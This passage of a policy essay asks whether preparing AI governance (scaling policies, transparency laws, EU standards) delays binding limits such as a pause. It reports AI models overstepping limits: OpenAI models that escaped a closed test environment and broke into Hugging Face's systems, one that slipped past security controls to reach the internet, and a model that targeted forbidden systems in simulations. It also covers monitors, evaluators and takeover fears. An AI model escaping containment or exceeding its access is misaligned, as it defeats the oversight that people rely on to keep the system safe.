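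This is the clearest case here of preparation that may have done harm. A country that thinks it is ready has less reason to check whether it is, and officials who have planned to cope with a disease may be slower to try stopping it. But Hallett does not show that Britain would have locked down sooner without the 2011 strategy. Hardly anyone had imagined a legal order to stay at home before March 2020, and a country with no plan might have been even slower.

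### The scientists who stopped first

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues could now splice DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might escape. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

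As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter, and began to relax them in 1978, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

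This is a strong precedent for supporters of acting first on AI. The scientists had no inspectors, no legal powers and no agreed way to measure the risk, but they stopped anyway and wrote the rules during the halt. Stopping also gave ambitious biologists a strong reason to finish the guidelines, because they could not do experiments they wanted to do until then. When people prepare first, the companies that would have to stop can carry on during the preparation, so they have no such reason to hurry.

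But that halt was much easier than a pause in AI would be. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and biologists could work on others in the meantime. Few laboratories had the skills, the researchers mostly knew each other, and many relied on the same public funders. Hardly any money was at stake yet, and Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The researchers and their neighbours would have been among the first victims of an accident, whereas AI developers spread the risk much more widely and hope to keep much of the profit.

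The moratorium was voluntary, so a similar measure for AI would not count as decisive action, which has to be binding. It also did nothing to restrain the Soviet Union, which was secretly setting up a programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons. Western governments did not find out for years. Many opponents of an AI pause fear a secret project of this kind, and trust among scientists would not reveal it.

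### What set the useful preparations apart

The table orders the cases roughly by how quickly governments or scientists acted.

| Case | Ready beforehand | What set off action | Time until action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian refugees, 2022 | A complete legal scheme | Russia's invasion | 8 days |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Legal power to take control | Evidence of insolvency | A few weeks |
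| US banks, 2008 | A memo of options | Lehman's bankruptcy | 28 days until the offer to banks |
| Covid-19 in Britain, 2020 | A plan for influenza | The global emergency declared on 30 January | 53 days until lockdown |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Nothing | Scientists' own warnings | 13 months until the moratorium |
| Ozone, 1987 | A framework treaty and a target date | The Antarctic ozone hole | 28 months until the Montreal Protocol |
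| Climate | A framework treaty | No single event | Almost 13 years until binding limits took effect |
| Refugees, 2015 | A complete legal scheme | Nothing sufficed | Never |

The fastest governments already had the power to act. In the bank rescue, the Treasury spent 18 of the 28 days getting that power from Congress, although it had drafted its options months earlier. If AI follows the same pattern, a law that lets officials halt large training runs would save more time than another study of how to do it. Swagel advises academics that whenever they write that the government should "force" a bank to do something, the next sentence should name the section of the legal code that allows it.

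However, having the legal power to act did not make governments willing to use it. The refugee cases are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the EU had the same law both times and politics decided whether governments used it. Preparation let them act quickly once they were willing. Failure to act therefore should not be blamed on having a framework, though a framework alone should not be expected to produce a pause.

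The useful preparations also allowed for surprises. American officials could drop the plan to buy mortgage assets because they had a broad law and a second option. British officials, by contrast, had a detailed plan for the wrong disease. Similarly, an AI plan that covers only enormous training runs might be useless if the danger came from better algorithms or an existing model.

These cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are famous because something dramatic happened. Plans that officials discarded unused don't become famous, and neither do campaigns that faded because a modest programme satisfied everyone. Some of the times would also change considerably if they were measured from a different event. And nobody can test whether governments would have acted sooner on climate change without the 1992 convention, or in 2020 without the influenza plan.

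The timing of the harm may limit the comparison with AI even more. Governments acted after banks had failed, refugees had crossed the border and people had begun dying of Covid-19. Many supporters of a pause want one before any comparable harm, because they think there may be no chance to recover afterwards. Only the ozone negotiators and the biologists of 1974 acted mainly on a forecast. The biologists gave up very little by stopping, and the ozone negotiators had satellite measurements and a continent-sized hole as evidence.

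## What has happened to flexible AI commitments and laws

The third premise of the delay argument is that flexible conditions get loosened or postponed when they are about to bind. By December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about this, because AI companies had spent three years revising their safety policies and governments had begun to miss their own deadlines. Several conditions were loosened or postponed shortly before they would have become burdensome.

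That alone doesn't show that preparation delays action. Depending on the case, preparation may have caused the delay, given somebody an excuse for it, or merely coincided with it.

### From a test result to a pause

The responsible scaling policies that people argued over in 2023 consist of if-then promises. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become a serious threat. A model that reaches that level needs safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back until they are.

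Only the last step amounts to a pause, and it is usually the most expensive. The company also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the policy, so the promise can weaken at any of these points.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original September 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

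Anthropic both loosened and tightened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. In the list of changes at the back of the policy, it calls the new version "more flexible and nuanced". It kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", but began testing every six months instead of every three. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more tests, because Anthropic now thought the early signs of this ability did not justify those safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research.

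A smaller change fits the premise better. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company narrowed the security standard for its third safety level on 14 May 2025. The standard already did not cover theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the revision excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, and guarding a model against a company's own senior engineers is hard. But Anthropic first put this safety level into effect later that month, so the revision made the standard easier to meet shortly before it applied.

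The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, a threshold in the old policy. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Under the new version, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, no competitor is close to having one, and Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has fallen behind them on safety. Neither promise covers a close race against at least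 one careless rival, the situation that most worries people who want a pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials could have helped, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its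 highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by choosing safeguards that it could easily provide. It thought this would violate the spirit of the policy, so it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic was fairly candid about the change, and critics of flexible conditions had predicted it.

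Anthropic says in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 had hoped to build a coalition around agreeing to stop under certain conditions, led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other companies did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on *Responsible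 Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong objected that if Anthropic had meant the policy to be conditional, it could have written it that way in the first place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise or used a right to amend it matters for how far to trust the company. The delay argument depends more on what the promise displaced. If Leahy and Gabe were right that scaling policies drew support away from a moratorium in 2023, the policies did cause a delay, and the people who settled for a conditional pause have now lost much of that too. But the events of 2026 don't strengthen Leahy and Gabe's evidence that the policies drew away support.

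Anthropic's experience also supports a different kind of preparation, which is giving a regulator the power to hold every AI company to the same standard. Anthropic kept its old promise when it could do so at what it calls reasonable cost, applying the third-level safeguards even though it could not be sure that its models had reached that level. It gave up the promise for higher levels partly because no government would require the same of its rivals. A regulator with that power would have removed this reason, but the tests would still have been ambiguous.

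Someone who thinks a pause by a single company is pointless would say that Anthropic corrected a mistake. That may be right, but it means outsiders should not have counted on the old promise.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs

Google DeepMind made its promise conditional on other companies a year before Anthropic did. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it planned to pause further deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Later that year it tightened its policy by extending its safety reviews to some models that it used only internally.

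OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. If a model reached Critical, the top rating, further development had to wait until safeguards had lowered the risk. OpenAI described pausing as a "last resort" that might still be necessary.

The equivalent rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this rule would let OpenAI end a halt by writing a document, but the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the difference is smaller than the word "specified" suggests.

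OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, it would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more careful than the rival.

But OpenAI also made the Critical rating for hacking easier to reach. In 2023 a model could reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever do. In 2025 OpenAI narrowed the range to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Without that change, the company might have had an excuse not to use the rating in 2026.

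OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level, so its rule for the most dangerous models was provisional from the start.

A company can also loosen a rule by interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach High, the next rating down, for hacking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, recounts that critics accused the company of omitting safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which this one had not shown it could do. OpenAI's reading is possible, though more convenient for the company, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk. But the adjoining list of required safeguards has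 no exception for models that lack this autonomy.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Both escaped from the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

Several outside experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, so OpenAI should have stopped developing them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading but pointed out a loophole. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented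 and promised a review, but did not answer Nolan's question about the rating.

OpenAI described what it did next in three posts from 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Astra was a different unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
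|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research tasks in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
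| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause. Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI slowed some of its most valuable work, apparently without any government forcing it to, and described the cost and delays as great. This is a better outcome than we would expect if flexible governance delayed decisive action. OpenAI also began monitoring models much more closely during training, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures seem to have helped. In simulated tests based on the July incident, Sol targeted systems it was not supposed to touch 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra might behave differently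 elsewhere, but people who prefer short, targeted stops to a general pause can reasonably cite the results.

But OpenAI did not halt development. It continued training at a smaller scale and paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements. Its defence would presumably be that on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it was sure, it had the safeguards, and it announced both in the same post. OpenAI never publicly rated a model Critical while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, so the rule about halting never clearly applied.

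OpenAI once imagined having more warning. In a hypothetical example from 2023, its staff forecast that a model will reach Critical for hacking within six months, and the company stops training it until the safeguards are ready. With Astra, OpenAI announced its suspicions the day after forming them.

A larger gap is that OpenAI's three posts give no separate rating for the unreleased model from the break-in, the one Calvin had asked about. OpenAI did confirm in August that it had rated Sol as High.

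OpenAI announced that it would change the framework 11 days after first suspecting that a model had reached the top threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was already rewriting the document. The timing closely fits the premise. The changes themselves would fit it if OpenAI dropped the promise to halt, but the company's stated aim was to cover more of the training process, which could make the rules stricter. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra under the existing framework, describing the model in its *Safety overview* as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

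It is also unclear how much the framework influenced the two-week pause. OpenAI says the pause came after the break-in, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The framework more clearly influenced the measures for Astra, which OpenAI introduced because of the Critical threshold.

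There is little reason to think the framework delayed anything stronger. No American official had an established procedure for ordering a halt, and without the framework critics would have had no published promise to cite against the company. The framework may have given OpenAI a milder kind of excuse, because a company that follows its own procedure can claim to have the situation under control. Outsiders could not easily check that claim in August. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside the company, which should make the next such claim easier to check.

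### European standards that were not ready

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the clearest case of unfinished preparation becoming a reason to wait. For "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, companies must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The law states these duties in general terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to write the technical details.

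The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that would postpone the duties until the standards and other guidance were available, or until final deadlines at the latest. The European Parliament and national governments preferred fixed dates and made the final deadlines the new starting dates.

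| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The missing standards were a fair reason for some delay, since companies would have had to guess how to comply. But dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year postponement in July 2025 partly because they feared that the rules would make Europe less competitive. For these companies, the unfinished preparation served as an excuse for delay, even if it was also a real obstacle.

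Another part of the same law shows that late preparation need not postpone a duty. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover the most capable systems, took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, even though experts finished the code of practice explaining them on 10 July instead of 2 May. Companies had only about three weeks to study the final code. The start date was probably easier to keep because the Commission could not fine companies for another year.

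Postponing the high-risk duties did not delay decisive action such as a pause, because none of them would slow frontier AI development. But it suggests that legislators will push back a deadline when the technical work is unfinished. A law that allowed a pause only once verification standards were ready would be open to the same kind of delay.

### Voluntary reviews in Washington

In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order under which companies can volunteer their most advanced models for government review before release. OpenAI then asked Congress, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, to make the reviews compulsory and assign them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill at about the same time. Congress had not passed any such law by early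 December.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that the proposed duties form a sequence in which most of the early steps are missing. Companies would have to measure their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to do this. They would also have to hire independent auditors every year, although hardly any organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI. She compares the duty to report "critical safety incidents" to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

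Even a finished version would let CAISI only recommend changes to a model, not block its release. If CAISI failed to complete a review in time, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission", since the rule would be weakest when reviewers were busiest. She suggests giving reviewers a limited extension instead. She also questions whether the government needs to build a private auditing industry when there are only about five frontier companies. Government staff might be able to start sooner and would be more independent.

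Khan's most important warning is about the order of steps. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress can cancel a state law at once, but testing methods could take years to develop. If one bill overrode the state laws and started work on testing methods, state rules that already work would disappear before the federal ones were ready. Preparation would then delay action even if nobody felt reassured by it or used it as an excuse. OpenAI describes a complete federal framework as coming first, so the danger lies in how Congress might carry out the plan.

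That had not happened by December, but it is hard to blame the existing delay on the June order. Trump opposed binding oversight before he signed it, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law in the years without such an order. However, the voluntary reviews do give members of Congress something to point to when voters ask what the government is doing. It is unknown whether any of them would otherwise have voted for compulsory testing.

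### Transparency as a first step

Several American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois have produced similar legislation.

SB 53 was a substitute for a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Because SB 1047 failed before SB 53 existed, SB 53 looks more like what supporters managed to save than a bill that crowded out a stronger one.

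Supporters of transparency laws hope these laws will lead to binding limits. In its proposal to Congress, OpenAI calls the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". There is some evidence that rules build up this way. Anthropic published a voluntary policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar ones. Legislators in California, New York and Europe then made such documents compulsory. Khan thinks Congress could adopt transparency rules quickly because these documents give it something to copy.

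On 10 June 2026 Anthropic, which had earlier campaigned for transparency, published a legislative proposal alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Dario Amodei. According to Khan, both would have the government test frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, with the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. This goes much further than asking companies to publish their plans. Later that year Amodei also called for pacing. His earlier support for a modest measure did not stop him from wanting a stronger one.

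It is less clear that transparency led him to that position, since models had become much more capable in the meantime. Anthropic also weakened its own promise to pause in February, then asked for rules on everyone in June, when Congress was unlikely to pass any. These decisions may look suspicious, but both are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it can't safely accept such limits alone.

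Even Amodei's June proposal falls short of decisive action, because the government would block the release of finished models but not the training of new ones. A company could keep using a blocked model internally, including for AI research, unless the law dealt with that separately. The steps so far lead more clearly towards safer products than towards a pause, and supporters of transparency who oppose a pause would be content to stop there.

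Making companies follow frameworks they write themselves also has a weakness, because a company that could be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and justify it. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents may just be a way to keep them tidy, but it also makes the voluntary promises easier to change without affecting anything a regulator can enforce.

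### London, Paris and the United Nations

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto. More than two years after winning the election, it had not introduced a bill, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in a speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

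Britain can't control American or Chinese companies alone, so there is a serious argument for negotiating an international agreement before legislating. But the two tasks don't obviously conflict. Britain could regulate Google DeepMind, which is based in London, while negotiating with other countries, and a working law might give it more influence in the talks. Supporters of the British bill to ban superintelligence see national action as a step towards an international agreement, whereas Burnham has made the agreement a reason to wait. Of the governments discussed here, Britain's comes closest to using preparation as an excuse, whatever its motives. However, it had already delayed its AI bill for two years before anyone proposed the compact, so the compact can't have caused most of the delay.

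The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is weaker than an agreement companies had already made. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

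At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, by contrast, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Most of the leading companies published something in time, which suggests that the deadline helped. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both weakened the promise not to develop such models by making their own versions of it depend on what competitors do.

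The Paris Call probably did not delay anything by itself, because the countries and companies that refused to sign such a mild text would hardly have accepted a strict one. But it shows how little those that did sign were prepared to promise each other, even four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A target date seems to have helped the ozone negotiators in the 1980s, but they had set it themselves. No government is required to meet Guterres's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet it.

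## Rules that need a judgement and rules that apply automatically

Most of the promises that AI companies have loosened required them to stop only if someone judged that a model was dangerous or that its safeguards were too weak. Similarly, a court can convict someone of dangerous driving only if it judges that the driving was dangerous, whereas a speed limit applies to every driver, including those who could safely go faster.

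If companies and officials tend to back down when a condition is about to take effect, a fixed limit on AI should hold up better than a ban on dangerous AI, which requires someone to judge what is dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody reaches a decision. Development continues while officials decide if the law only lets them block models they find unsafe, but the company has to wait if the law requires approval in advance. A cap on computing power applies without anyone having to judge a particular model.

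### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

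Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

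Eleven weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
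3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", a passage quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

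Only the waiting period would slow AI research without anyone first finding a model unsafe. A risk assessment slows nothing unless somebody acts on it, evaluators can only report what they see, and the power to block a model matters only if the government is willing to use it. Amodei also sensibly wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process so that they aren't arbitrary, but a law would have to specify whether the company must wait during that process.

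None of the five was federal law by early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and their leaders want a bill, but the White House may resist one, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Anthropic's measures are voluntary. Besides adopting its 14-day waiting period, it has started working with evaluators and has delayed pretraining its next model, the first big stage of training, from November until at least January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got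 around security controls and reached the internet without permission.

Amodei had already conceded to critics of preparation, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, that the policies safety advocates had concentrated on were "not enough". He wrote that these advocates, including Anthropic, had favoured policies that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports, which had felt like all that was possible. A critic could say that advocates who ask only for what seems possible help to limit what is possible. But Amodei also had a practical reason for starting with transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so he thought detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

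### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei considers a pause undesirable for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, he expects AI to bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

He also thinks that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Using 2023's models to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

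That hope is in tension with his worry about China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The time he would like to gain is therefore longer than the lead he wants to keep. He would deal with this partly through tighter export controls and partly through talks with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could cover, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

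However, the American lead may not be fixed. Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American algorithms, so slower frontier progress in America would also slow them down, though it is hard to say by how much. People who expect China to catch up anyway have good reason to accept only short limits that the government can lift quickly.

### Evaluators without penalties

Karpf objects to the one step that Anthropic took at once. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and threatens enormous fines to enforce this. He thinks evaluators at an AI company would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

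Pay is part of the problem. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees they work beside earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic. He also cites the critic SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

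Still, monitoring can have an effect without penalties. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei relied on its findings when he explained why he had changed his mind about the pace of AI. But those findings did not require Anthropic's competitors to change anything. Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary arrangement. If Congress passes the law that Amodei outlined in November, evaluators would be compulsory and the government could block a model, which would answer much of the objection.

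### Pacing by safety case

Amodei's fifth principle resembles what the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes ways to slow it, calls safety-case-based pacing. A company that wants to deploy a model would write a safety case arguing that the model will not cause harm or escape human control, and outside auditors would examine it. If they found the argument convincing, the company could go ahead. Otherwise, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The company would repeat the process for its next model.

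On paper this is a strict rule, because the company has to stop if it can't make its case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that it would be strict in practice, and thinks it would be the wrong rule even if auditors made no mistakes. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected.

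A rule about deployment also does not cover what happens inside the company. Spies could steal an unreleased model, or the methods for building it, and use them without any safeguards. Companies might release fewer models and run fewer revealing tests to avoid evidence that would force them to stop, so the public would know less about what AI can do. Westover also thinks rivals will not believe a company that promises to stop at some unspecified time. If it slows down now, to its own disadvantage, they have a reason to take it seriously.

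Westover's other main objection is that nobody can at present write a convincing safety case, even in theory, for a model capable of doing great harm. A company can easily make the case for a weak model by showing that it is unable to do anything terrible, but for a more capable one it has to show that the model won't. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while the companies, their investors and perhaps the government pressed them to let development continue. He expects approval to become a formality, and the companies to carry on dangerously but "now with a stamp of approval".

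If he is right, a safety-case system would weaken demand for a real limit, as critics fear preparation in general would. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests already give some support to his point about unclear results. His prediction about auditors is less certain, because no country has yet given outside auditors the power to halt frontier AI development.

Amodei's version avoids some of these problems. His risk assessments would cover security as well as alignment, and companies would have to make them when they start training, well before release. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that companies that comply with the law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This would make approval less useful as an excuse. Mowshowitz agrees about liability but thinks it isn't enough on its own, and he considers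 even Anthropic's standards of safety "woefully inadequate". Lawsuits would also be little help after the kind of catastrophe a pause is meant to prevent.

### The case for judgement

Automatic limits restrain careful companies as much as careless ones, and they may stop harmless or useful work. For example, they may stop alignment research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more capable too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues for slowdown tools that are not too blunt and that officials can adjust as evidence emerges, so that AI advances slowly during the period when work on reducing risk is most useful.

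The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the best system, if governments could run it well, would limit risk itself, as judged by independent assessors. For example, a company might have to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, since this would lower each company's assessed risk. They could also advance quickly whenever they had a strong safety case. A fixed cap on computing power would not reward safer algorithms or strong safety cases.

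The example also shows why such a limit would be hard to apply. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to more than 11 percent over a year, so most people would want a much lower threshold, and nobody can reliably tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Lifland and colleagues add that a system based on subjective assessments would hold up less well under an incompetent or malicious government. This should interest people who oppose a pause because they distrust officials, since a uniform cap could do a lot of economic damage but would give a minister less opportunity to punish one company and favour another.

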